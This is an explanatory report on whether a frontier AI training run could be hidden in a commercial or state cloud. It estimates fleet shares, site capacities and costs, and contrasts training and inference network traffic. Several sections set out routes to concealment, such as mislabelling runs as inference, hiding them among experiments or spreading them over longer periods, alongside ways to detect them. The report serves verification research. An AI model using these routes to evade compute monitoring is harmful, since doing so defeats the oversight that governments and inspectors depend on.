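# Whether a frontier AI training run can be hidden inside a large commercial or state cloud

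## What it would mean to hide a training run in a cloud

A large AI model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, and training is the calculation that sets them. Computers run the unfinished model on data, measure how far its output is from the target, adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this many thousands of times. A frontier training run is a training run large enough to produce one of the most capable models of its day. It uses thousands of accelerators (chips built for AI calculation, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs) for weeks or months.

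Few organisations control that many accelerators. Most that do are cloud providers, which run data centres and rent out computing capacity, and some are states. Their machines run thousands of jobs for many users at once. Researchers, and more recently people inside the AI companies, have proposed limiting the largest training runs or requiring them to be registered. These rules can be enforced only if someone can detect the runs, and a cloud seems like a good place to hide one among other users' jobs.

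### Training, inference and the size of a run

Inference means running a finished model to answer requests. A developer trains a model over a few months and may then run inference on it for years. Training creates new abilities and inference uses existing ones, so rules meant to slow the advance of AI bear mainly on training. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, describes two ways to verify compliance with such rules. Inference-only verification would establish that monitored chips only run permitted models. Training verification would allow some training and check that it stays within agreed restrictions, such as a cap on its size. Lui considers training verification arguably the harder technical job.

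Training and inference overlap more than they used to. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent example. The developers first ran pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of data, on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips for 21.9 days. They then ran about four weeks of reinforcement learning on roughly 10,500 chips. In this stage, the model attempts tasks, which is inference, and the training system scores the attempts and adjusts the model's parameters to favour the better ones. The developers used between 3.9 and 5.4 chips for inference for every chip that adjusted parameters, so only about a sixth to a fifth of the chips were adjusting parameters.

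The usual measure of a run is its total FLOP, one FLOP being a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Four factors determine it:

total FLOP = number of chips × rated speed of each chip × utilisation × running time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that the job turns into useful calculation. It is always below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data, memory and one another. An Nvidia H100 has a rated speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Ten thousand of them at 40% utilisation for 30 days (2.6 million seconds) would perform about 10^25 FLOP. Anyone who knows how many chips a customer holds, and for how long, can therefore calculate the maximum size of any run without looking inside the machines. They cannot tell from this how hard the chips worked, or whether the work all went into one model.

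Fleets mix many kinds of chip, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI, in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, which makes Google's TPUv7 equal to about 2.3 H100s. No fixed amount of computing makes a run "frontier", and a run that would have stood out in 2023 is now modest. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 90 to 100 days to train, but Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 runs of that size every month.

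Chips that train one model together also have to exchange results, usually after every step. They do this over a back-end network, which is separate from the network that carries users' requests. Beam's developers used racks of 72 chips. Each chip could move 1.8 terabytes a second to and from others in its rack, and had a 400-gigabit-per-second link to chips in other racks.

### What a large fleet is doing

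A fleet is all the accelerators that one company or state operates, across all its sites. The largest fleets belong to the hyperscalers, which in the United States are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. All except Meta rent part of their capacity to other companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. A customer who rents is a tenant. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) uses "compute provider" broadly enough to include companies like Meta that mainly supply themselves. The broad sense is useful here because a company can hide its own run as well as a customer's.

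Some of the biggest tenants are AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Anthropic gets most of its capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and some from SpaceX, according to its share prospectus (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026). The rest of a cloud company's hardware has a mix of uses. Google says about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, which includes both outside customers and businesses using Google's own Gemini models (Epoch AI, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, 2026). The other half goes to Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, and to internal products such as recommender systems, the models that choose which videos, posts and advertisements a user sees. Outside estimates suggest that Meta divided its capacity roughly evenly between frontier AI and recommender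 systems in mid-2025.

A program called the scheduler assigns chips to jobs. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works for Google's internal TPU jobs, which include training, live serving of users and bulk inference. Each job requests a number of chips in a particular arrangement, from a single TPU to several large blocks of them, and cannot start until the scheduler has found them all. Over one year, the largest size class of jobs took up a growing share of the fleet. A very large job is therefore not unusual at a company like Google, but it still has to get its chips through the scheduler.

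Training jobs are also common. *Look Before You Launch* (Askari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's fleet handles about 25,000 attempts to run a training job on a typical day, from some 660 types of model on more than 20 types of hardware. A detector that flagged every training job would be useless there. Most of these jobs are probably far smaller than a frontier run. *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) covers recommendation and ranking models chosen because they use the most chips, yet its test jobs ran on 8 to 256 H100s for 10 to 12 hours. The largest used about 128 chip-days, while Beam's pretraining alone used about 135,000 on faster chips.

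A hidden training run would be harder to find among an AI laboratory's own workloads. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its computing capacity about evenly between research and inference in 2025. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments rather than to the final runs that produced released models. Large experiments resemble a frontier run much more closely than recommender jobs do, and they may also use the same code and staff.

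### Why anyone needs to see the run

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Seven would send inspectors to data centres, and four would require an authority's approval before a training run starts. The idea of an international agreement now has support within the industry. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since proposed that developers commit to common limits, which they would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models better. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen,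 Lifland and Westover, 2026) calls this plan good but weaker than the alternatives.

Some of these limits do not mention computing capacity. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that they still depend on it, because the obvious way around any of them is to do the forbidden work on chips that nobody effectively monitors. Lifland concludes that nearly every proposal short of switching the chips off needs verified reports of what companies use them for.

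*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two main ways to show that chips are not being used for a large training run. An operator can show that the chips cannot do it, for instance because the links between small groups of them are too slow. Or it can show that the chips spent so many hours on other work that too few remain for a large run. The first way restricts what a commercial cloud can sell, while the second lets the cloud keep running but depends entirely on being able to tell one kind of work from another.

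If nobody can reliably tell training from other workloads, a pause on training becomes much more expensive. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) predicts that a treaty signed today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, because the technical tools are not ready. With working tools, the data centres could switch back on and serve users. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that a small group of engineers is building such tools.

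Even if a training run is visible, a cap on FLOP may not be a wise rule, because it can still miss the models that matter. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) leaves that separate problem open.

### A hidden run and a hidden building

Someone can train a model in secret by making undeclared use of a known data centre or by using an undeclared one. Baker and colleagues treat these as separate problems for an inspector. Koopmanschap and Barten make the same distinction and add a third task, tracking newly made chips so that they do not end up in unknown hands.

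A training run hidden in a known cloud leaves almost completely different evidence from a secret data centre. A secret data centre needs a building, cooling equipment, a power supply and chips that have gone missing from sales records. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. None of this helps to detect a run in a known cloud. The building is on the map, its owner bought the chips openly, and the electricity use has an innocent explanation, so the only thing in doubt is what the chips are computing.

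If a cloud operator must declare what its chips do, it can hide a training run by leaving it out of the declaration or by describing it as something else, such as inference for customers. Leaving it out creates chip-hours with no declared work. Compute accounting looks for these by comparing the work a site declares with the work its chips could have done. Detecting a false description requires an independent check that the declared job really happened.

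Baker and colleagues point out that a cheater will choose whichever route is least likely to be discovered, or combine routes. Good monitoring of clouds could therefore push a determined state towards secret sites. Finding those sites requires its own methods and is a separate problem from detecting a run hidden in a cloud, where the inspector already knows the location of the chips.

### Who has to be deceived

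Whether a run is hidden depends on who is looking. Three cases need separate answers: a tenant hiding a run from its provider, a provider hiding one from a government, and a state hiding one from other states.

In the tenant case, only the customer's own people know about the training run, and they have to deceive the provider's staff and any automatic checks the provider has set up. The tenant is in a weak position because the provider owns the chips, cables and power meters. It also cannot conceal how many chips it rents, because it pays for them. Heim and colleagues note that providers hold billing records and can obtain basic technical data on how customers use the hardware, but cannot check finer details, such as the type of training data, without access to the customer's code and data. The tenant must therefore hide what the chips are computing, or that several apparently unrelated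 customers are really one.

A landlord usually knows who its largest tenants are. Anthropic, for example, agreed in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from xAI, according to Epoch AI's May 2026 analysis. The landlord also knows that this tenant trains models, so such a tenant could hide only a particular run that exceeds some limit, among the many runs everyone expects of it. Even lawful tenants worry about how much their landlords can infer. Anthropic told investors that its suppliers may "gain insight" into its business and its computing needs, Forlini reported.

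In the provider case, the company that operates the fleet has to deceive a government or an auditor acting for one. The engineers who assign the chips and keep the job running know about it or could easily find out. The run may belong to a tenant whose secret the provider has agreed to keep, or it may be the provider's own, with no customer or contract to leave a trace. Heim and colleagues would extend the rules to such internal use, so that an AI company could not avoid them by not counting itself as a customer. The scheduler records and network logs that would expose a tenant acting alone now come from the party under suspicion, so the government needs evidence that the provider cannot edit. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) look for large training runs in a facility's power draw "without trusting the operator".

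In the state case, a government has to deceive other governments about machines that it owns or can command. Baker and colleagues borrow terms from computer security for the two parties. The Prover has to show that it is keeping the rules, and the Verifier checks. When the Prover is a state, its officials, the operator and the engineers may all know about the run. That could be many people, which makes a leak more likely, but a state has ways of keeping them quiet that no company has. It also decides which foreign inspectors and instruments to admit. Baker and colleagues want methods that would work "even against states determined to conceal non-compliance", which is much harder than catching a customer who has broken a cloud company's terms.

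Which case applies depends on the outermost party that shares the secret. A tenant who has bribed one technician still has to hide the run from the provider. If the provider's management is complicit, they and the tenant only have to hide it from the government, and if the government is complicit too, all three only have to hide it from other governments.

An inspector who finds an undeclared run on a cloud company's chips will not know at first who hid it. Baker and colleagues suggest using reporting duties to help determine this. A provider or host government should notice a violation in its own facilities or territory sooner than an international inspector would, so one that reported nothing looks complicit. This inference is fair only if a provider can distinguish a frontier run from the other work on its machines.

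## How much of a fleet a frontier training run takes up

The factors that determine a run's total FLOP also give the number of chips it needs:

chips needed = total FLOP ÷ (rated speed of each chip × utilisation × running time)

In mid-2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI, an independent research institute, was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. An H100 chip has a rated speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, it completes about 3.08 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days (7.78 million seconds), so a run of Grok 4's size would need just over 160,000 H100s for that period.

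The number of chips the run needs depends heavily on utilisation. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15–35% for pretraining on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower memory and links. At 35% the run would need about 186,000 chips, and at 15% about 433,000. For reinforcement learning they assume no more than 20%, because so much of it is inference.

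Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, which implies fewer chips, about 114,000 H100s for 90 days. This agrees with the FLOP estimate only if the chips ran at about 57% utilisation, which is high for 16-bit work. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, which chips do faster, would help to explain the lower count. At the 8-bit speed that Denain and Wu use, the run needs about 106,000 chips at 40% utilisation. Epoch AI warns that its estimates for Grok 4 rely largely on public statements from xAI, which are often vague. A reasonable middle value is 160,000 chips, but the true number could easily be a third lower or, if the chips ran inefficiently, twice as high.

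Newer models have probably used more. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, speculated from Anthropic's overall chip supply that the company trained its Mythos model with around 10^27 FLOP. That would take about 325,000 H100s for 90 days. Better estimates are hard to make because the leading companies no longer publish the details. When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI sometimes infers a model's training FLOP from its benchmark scores. In tests on models of known size, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI does not use it for models trained to reason at length, which include many recent ones.

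### Shares of the largest fleets

Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world total. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%. The five American hyperscalers together owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's ownership data. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives figures for the capacity each leading AI developer uses, whether or not it owns the chips.

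| Capacity at the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents (90% range) | Share taken by a run of Grok 4's size | Share taken by a run ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all chips owned | 4.98 million (4.25–5.85) | 3% (3–4%) | 33% |
| Google, chips in operation | 3.42 million (2.62–4.55) | 5% (4–6%) | 48% |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | 9% (7–13%) | 93% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | 10% (6–16%) | 103% |
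| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | 14% (9–19%) | 137% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | 16% (10–27%) | 163% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | 26% (23–29%) | 264% |

These shares assume 40% utilisation and 90 days, and the ranges reflect only the uncertainty about the fleets. Google has two rows because chips come into use some time after their maker records the sale. Epoch AI assumes a delay of half a quarter to two quarters, which leaves about 1.6 million of Google's H100-equivalents in storage, in transit or in unfinished data centres, nearly ten times what the run needs. An inspector with only sales records could not tell whether a missing block of chips was in use or still awaiting installation.

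The estimates vary in quality. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this into a number of chips using the mix Nvidia was selling. A second method, based on OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, gave a similar result of 1.64 million H100-equivalents. The Anthropic figure comes mainly from a memo in which OpenAI described its competitor's capacity to investors. For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI had to estimate the laboratory's share of Google's capacity, which it put at between a third and two thirds.

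Estimates like these are too uncertain to reveal a hidden run by subtracting known uses. The 90% range for Google's operating fleet is 1.9 million H100-equivalents wide, about twelve times the size of the run. Even for SpaceXAI, whose fleet is the best documented of the five developers', the width of the range is almost equal to the size of the run. Compute accounting needs an exact inventory, which only the operator or an on-site inspector can supply.

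Measuring fleets in H100-equivalents also adds some error. The unit is based on the H100's rated 8-bit speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second, which is twice its 16-bit speed, so using it in the formula for a 16-bit run would give half the right number of chips. Rated speed also leaves out memory and the links between chips, which affect how much work a fleet can do. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a finding from November 2026 that the world's rated computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. Two fleets with the same number of H100-equivalents may therefore train a model at quite different speeds.

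### Larger runs, longer runs and growing fleets

A run ten times larger than Grok 4's would need about 1.6 million H100-equivalents for 90 days. That was nearly all the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, and more than any of the other four developers had. Only the largest hyperscalers could have supplied it. Even Google would have had to commit about half of its working chips, so nobody could have hidden the run among other jobs.

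Fleets have grown a lot since then. If Google's grew in line with the world's capacity, it now has about 13 million H100-equivalents, and a run of Grok 4's size would take 1.3% of them. In May 2026 Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to roughly quadruple their capacity during the year, to about 7 million and 4.8 million H100-equivalents. A run of that size would then take 2% of OpenAI's capacity and 3% of Anthropic's. Spending figures from November fit this forecast well for Anthropic, whose compute spending is growing fourfold a year. OpenAI's spending is growing threefold, so its capacity may be nearer 5 million.

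A run of fixed size thus takes up a smaller share of every fleet each year, which matters if a rule sets a fixed limit in FLOP. But frontier runs are growing. According to Epoch AI, training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six. If that pace continues while world capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, the share of the world's chips that a frontier run needs will nearly double every year. The tenfold run would take about 13% of Google's estimated fleet at the end of 2026, a third of Anthropic's and between a quarter and a third of OpenAI's. A run of that size is a realistic possibility, since Epoch AI projected when it launched its database of data centres that the largest run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

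A developer can use fewer chips by training for longer. Spread over 180 days, a run of Grok 4's size needs about 81,000 H100s, equal to 1.6% of the chips Google owned at the end of 2025 and 5% of what OpenAI used. Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, but argues that runs longer than about nine months do not make economic sense, because a developer who waits can start with better chips and methods and may still finish first. Over nine months, the same run would need about 54,000 H100s.

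A slower run is less conspicuous on any given day, but it uses just as many chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, training Grok 4 takes 14.6 million H100-days, whether the run lasts three months or nine. That is about 1.2% of the time available over a full year on the chips Google was operating at the end of 2025. To be sure of finding a run of either length, an inspector who audits the whole year has to account for more than 98.8% of the fleet's time. An inspector who visits occasionally is more likely to catch the longer run, because it is under way on more days.

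### Few sites have enough chips

The figures so far suggest that Google could hide a frontier run in its fleet fairly easily. But they cover the whole fleet, and a run's chips have to share a fast back-end network, which in practice usually means being at the same site. Distant data centres can train one model together, but Epoch AI describes this as uncommon and says developers have demonstrated it only below frontier scale.

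In late November 2026 the largest AI data centre in Epoch AI's database was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with about 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. The next largest were OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas (1,019,000), Amazon's New Carlisle campus for Anthropic (818,000), Meta's Prometheus (770,000) and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta (769,000). A run of Grok 4's size would take 11% of Colossus 2 and about a fifth of each of the last three. A run ten times as large would not fit in any of the five within 90 days. Over 180 days it would fill more than half of Colossus 2 and four fifths of Abilene, and would barely fit in New Carlisle. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027.

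The number of suitable sites falls quickly below these largest ones. By early June 2026, about 17 of the sites in Epoch AI's data had enough capacity for a 90-day run of Grok 4's size, several only just. Three of the 17 belonged to Google, with roughly 210,000, 220,000 and 310,000 H100-equivalents. A run that takes 3% of Google's total computing capacity would therefore take more than half of the largest site, or about three quarters of either of the other two.

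This count is uncertain. The data then covered only about 26% of the world's AI computing capacity, and although Epoch AI had looked for the largest sites first, it has probably missed some medium-sized ones. Outside the record-holders, it expects its capacity estimates to be within a factor of 1.5 of the truth about 80% of the time, and an error of that size is enough to move several sites across the threshold. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that its coverage had risen to 44% of world capacity by September. Even if there were three times as many suitable sites as counted, an inspector would have about fifty places to examine.

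A site's total capacity also overstates what one job can use. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), operators may run many workloads at a site or divide it between users. Three companies share the chips at Colossus 2: SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding-tool maker Cursor. SpaceXAI built the site in large blocks, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). It started with a cluster of about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, then added a second cluster of 110,000 newer GB300s and later at least 220,000 more chips. One GB200 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so the Grok 4-sized run would need about 64,000 GB200s, or about 58% of the first cluster. In late 2024, a single cluster of 100,000 H100s for frontier training made up roughly 15% of Meta's total AI computing capacity.

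At a shared site, it is normal for a frontier run and a customer's work to run side by side, so heavy use of the site reveals very little about who is training what. According to SpaceX's share prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), the company was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2 while renting capacity there and at Colossus 1 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month.

### Little capacity stands idle

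An operator with plenty of spare chips could start a secret run without disturbing anyone, but power readings alone are a poor guide to how many chips are free. Epoch AI reports that AI data centres typically draw 60–80% of their power capacity on average, and attributes the gap to idle time and maintenance. It also estimates that hardware in training draws only about three quarters of its peak power, so a similar gap would appear even if every chip were busy. Free chips may also be broken, between jobs or scattered in groups too small for a large training run.

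Market conditions also suggest a shortage of computing power. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a model by two of its researchers in which the world's capacity to generate text with AI grows three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold. Epoch AI also reports that GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry was not buying enough computing power to meet demand, even with nearly $700 billion of capital spending expected from the hyperscalers in 2026.

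A provider that wanted 160,000 linked H100s for a secret run would therefore probably have to take them from paying customers, who would wait longer, or from an internal team, which would lose part of its allocation. Either group might ask why. The provider would also lose revenue. Epoch AI puts the cost of training Grok 4 at about $490 million, using rental prices of $1.90 to $2.20 per H100-hour. A company the size of Google could afford this, so the cost is more likely to show up in its accounts than to stop the run.

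If a tenant does the training, the same sum appears on its cloud bill. A bill that size would expose a small company but reveal little about a large one. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, about twenty times the cost of Grok 4's training. A customer like that already has the chips for such a run and would not need to order more.

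### How AI labs divide their chips

AI labs are best placed to free up chips quietly because much of their capacity goes to work that outsiders never see. Epoch AI puts the half of OpenAI's capacity used for research at roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A training run the size of Grok 4's would use 18% of that research capacity for three months. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 computing budget on research and training. Epoch AI infers from the company's accounts that Google DeepMind has a research capacity on the order of 1 million H100-equivalents, though it calls this evidence weak.

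Only a small part of this research capacity goes to the runs that produce finished models. Denain and Wu estimated what proportion of three companies' spending on research computing went to these final runs, including both pretraining and the later stages. For OpenAI in 2024, it was 9.6%, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. It was 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The rest went to experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, and models that the companies never released.

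These percentages measure money, and the final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher, because experiments waste more chip time on failed jobs, debugging and waiting, while engineers tune a final run to keep the hardware busy. The MiniMax figure also depends heavily on a guess about one video model, without which it could fall to about 12%. Still, the pattern holds for companies of very different sizes in two countries, so a lab's total research computing is a poor guide to whether a large run has taken place. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less compute in its final training run than the earlier GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI probably used more in total to develop it.

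How much a lab would have to hide depends on what a rule forbids. If it forbids only training runs above a certain size, the lab can do its experiments openly and hide only the final run. If it forbids the whole effort to build a stronger model, the lab must hide the experiments too, and at the ratios Denain and Wu found, the secret programme would cost four to ten times as much as the final run. A developer that copies methods already proven elsewhere might need fewer experiments. Denain and Wu found a possible case of this at MiniMax but not at Z.ai, which is too little evidence to rely on.

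Under the narrower rule, a lab could pause some of its experiments and use their chips for the forbidden run. Its total chip use and its bill from the cloud provider would stay the same, and no customer would lose capacity, but the size of its jobs would change. Hundreds of experiments can occupy 160,000 chips without most of those chips ever communicating with one another, whereas a single training run on the same chips would keep them all communicating for months.

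## How training traffic differs from inference traffic

The chips in a training run have to communicate because they are all adjusting the same parameters. Chips that serve users can work more independently, since the parameters stay fixed and users' requests don't depend on one another. Training therefore sends more traffic over the cables between machines, though serving the largest models now takes a lot of communication too.

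### One training step

Training repeats a cycle called a step. The chips start with a batch of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). In the forward pass, the batch goes through the model's layers in order. Each layer transforms the numbers it receives, called activations, and passes them to the next, and the last layer predicts the next token at each point in the text. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and calculates each parameter's gradient, which is how much a small change in that parameter would change the prediction error. The chips then combine the gradients from every part of the batch, use them to update the parameters, and begin the next step.

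Each training step processes a large batch of tokens. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, trained on about 3.2 million tokens per step, comparable to 26 copies of Dante's *Divine Comedy* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, *The Life of a Token*, 2026). Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's 2024 model with 405 billion parameters, processed about 16 million tokens per step, with each step taking roughly 6.2 seconds.

Models of this size do not fit on one chip. At 16 bits each, 100 billion parameters fill 200 gigabytes, and training often needs four to ten times as much memory as the parameters alone, because the chips must also store gradients, activations and the running statistics used to update the parameters. Developers therefore have to split the work across chips, and how they split it determines what data travels over which links.

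### Four ways to split the work

In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model, called a replica, and processes its own share of the batch. The replicas do not need to communicate until the end of the step, when they must add up their gradients in an exchange as large as the model.

Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a few consecutive layers, so only neighbours in the pipeline communicate. A chip sends its activations to the chip with the next layers, and during the backward pass the corresponding gradients return along the same path.

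Tensor parallelism splits the calculation inside each layer across several chips, which have to combine their partial results before the layer is finished. This normally takes two exchanges per layer in the forward pass and two more in the backward pass. The chips wait for each exchange, so developers usually keep them inside one machine or rack, where the links are fastest.

In mixture-of-experts models, some layers consist of many separate blocks, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. Expert parallelism places these experts on different chips. At each of these layers, a small routing network selects experts for each token, and the chips send the tokens to those experts and then send the results back. Any chip may need to send data to any other, a pattern known as all-to-all.

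Avesani and colleagues work out the traffic for a small model, with 128 million parameters, on eight chips:

| Type of parallelism | Data exchanged | How often | Links that usually carry it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 256 MB of gradients | Once per step | Back-end network between machines |
| Pipeline | 50 MB between neighbours | Once forward and once backward per portion of the batch | Back-end network, over short distances |
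| Tensor | 50 MB of activations | Every 1.5 ms forward, every 3 ms backward | Links inside a machine or rack |
| Expert | 44 MB sent by each chip | Four times per expert layer | Links inside a rack if the group fits, otherwise the back-end network |

A frontier run combines several of these methods, and their traffic overlaps. For most of Llama 3.1 405B's training, each replica of the model spanned 128 chips, with tensor and pipeline parallelism inside each replica and data parallelism between replicas.

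### How much data the gradients take

The operation that adds up the gradients and gives every replica the total is an all-reduce. If each of n replicas simply sent its full gradient to all the others, it would send n − 1 copies. A common alternative arranges the replicas in a ring and cuts the gradient into n pieces. In each round, every replica passes one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own values. After n − 1 rounds, each replica holds one finished piece of the total, and another n − 1 rounds carry the finished pieces around the ring. That makes 2(n − 1) rounds, each moving 1/n of the gradient:

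data sent by each replica = 2 × (n − 1) ÷ n × size of the gradient

With many replicas, this comes to about twice the size of the gradient, however many more join.

Avesani and colleagues also trained a small model on up to seven machines, with one chip each and 10-gigabit links between them. With the links at full speed and 16-bit gradients, the formula gives 0.20 seconds per exchange for two machines, 0.31 for four and 0.35 for seven. They measured 0.17, 0.25 and 0.34 seconds. The slightly shorter times may mean the machines began sending before they had finished calculating. The exchange took 15% of the step with two machines and 24% with seven.

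The same formula gives a rough estimate of a frontier run's traffic. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, 16-bit (two-byte) gradients, at least a hundred replicas, and a step time of ten seconds. The gradient is 2 terabytes, so each replica sends about 4 terabytes per step, or 3.2 terabits a second on average, and receives as much. Many developers save memory by dividing the parameters among the replicas and fetching them when needed, which raises the volume by about half.

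If each replica occupies 256 chips, each with a 400-gigabit link to the back-end network, the average load is 12.5 gigabits per second per chip, about 3% of the link's capacity. At full speed, the exchange would take about a third of a second. Measurements averaged over a minute would therefore show a nearly idle link, while readings every few milliseconds would show little traffic for most of the step and then a burst at full capacity. Developers often spread the exchange over part of the backward pass to save time, which makes the burst longer and reduces its peak rate.

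A serving cluster sends its users very little data by comparison. Llama 3.1 405B generated about 1,000 tokens a second on 16 chips, so 256 chips would produce 16,000 at the same rate per chip. Each token is only a few bytes, but *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) reports that the format in which services stream answers adds about 200 bytes per token. The cluster would therefore send about 3.3 megabytes a second, less than a hundred-thousandth of what one training replica of the same size sends to the others. Even if the cluster generated text twenty times faster, the training replica would still send 6,000 times as much.

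*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* makes a similar comparison for Llama 3.1 405B. A group of 128 chips would send 131 gigabytes of gradients a second in training, but would take in only 85 kilobytes of text a second when processing users' prompts, about 1.5 million times less. Based on this gap, the report gives an example of how a treaty might cap the links between such groups at 125 kilobytes a second. Loading the model at that speed would take about 75 days, so even a cluster that only serves users would occasionally need a faster connection.

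These ratios compare traffic between chips with text that crosses the edge of the cluster. They help a regulator who can restrict the links, because a serving group that fits within the limit needs only text from outside. They are less useful to an inspector who has to observe an ordinary cloud, because training also brings in little text. Each of Llama's 128-chip groups needed about 45 kilobytes a second, half the serving figure. Heim and colleagues expected limited traffic with the outside world to be one of the marks of frontier training. That could help to distinguish training from a busy chatbot, but a cluster generating synthetic training data for its owner would also send little to users. In a cloud with unrestricted links, the fair comparison is between the back-end traffic of training and that of inference.

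### What measurements of training show

Meta built its back-end networks specifically for training, and its front-end network carries training data, saved copies of models and logs. *RDMA over Ethernet for Distributed AI Training at Meta Scale* (Gangidi, Miao and colleagues, 2024) describes several of these back-end networks, including one of 24,000 chips, 16,000 of which Meta used to train a large version of Llama 3. Training traffic has fewer separate flows than normal data centre traffic, and they are more repetitive and predictable. The flows switch on and off within milliseconds, and a single flow can fill a chip's link during a burst. In production jobs on 128 chips, each chip averaged four network connections for all-reduces and 15 for all-to-all exchanges. Jobs with tens of thousands of chips do not look completely different at this level, because each exchange still involves at most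 a few hundred of them.

More recent measurements show that training traffic is regular within a step. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) measured a run of a 145-billion-parameter model in which each chip alternated between calculating and sending data. For every small slice of the batch, the chip sent one block of data in the forward pass and one in the backward pass, and the durations stayed the same throughout training. *Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding* (2026) includes a real trace from 256 Nvidia A100s training an 18-billion-parameter model. Flows competed for the same links 65,870 times, but in only 1,488 distinct patterns. By contrast, *Beyond Traffic Matrix* (2026) describes traditional cloud traffic as predictable in bulk but random in its details.

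This regularity is strong enough for operators to use. *LLMPrism* (2025) describes a tool for a production training platform that, without access to customers' code, identifies individual jobs from their network flows, works out which kinds of parallelism they use and reconstructs the timing of their steps. The tool is meant to diagnose slow jobs on a platform built for training, so its success there does not show that it could pick out a training run among large serving jobs.

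Much of the training traffic never leaves the server, so network switches cannot record it. In simulations with identical chips in *On the Impact of Intra-node Communication* (2025), between 80% and 100% of training traffic stayed inside a server, depending on the types of parallelism used. The percentages would differ on a real cluster. But gradients exchanged between replicas on different servers must cross the network, and this traffic is the clearest sign of training.

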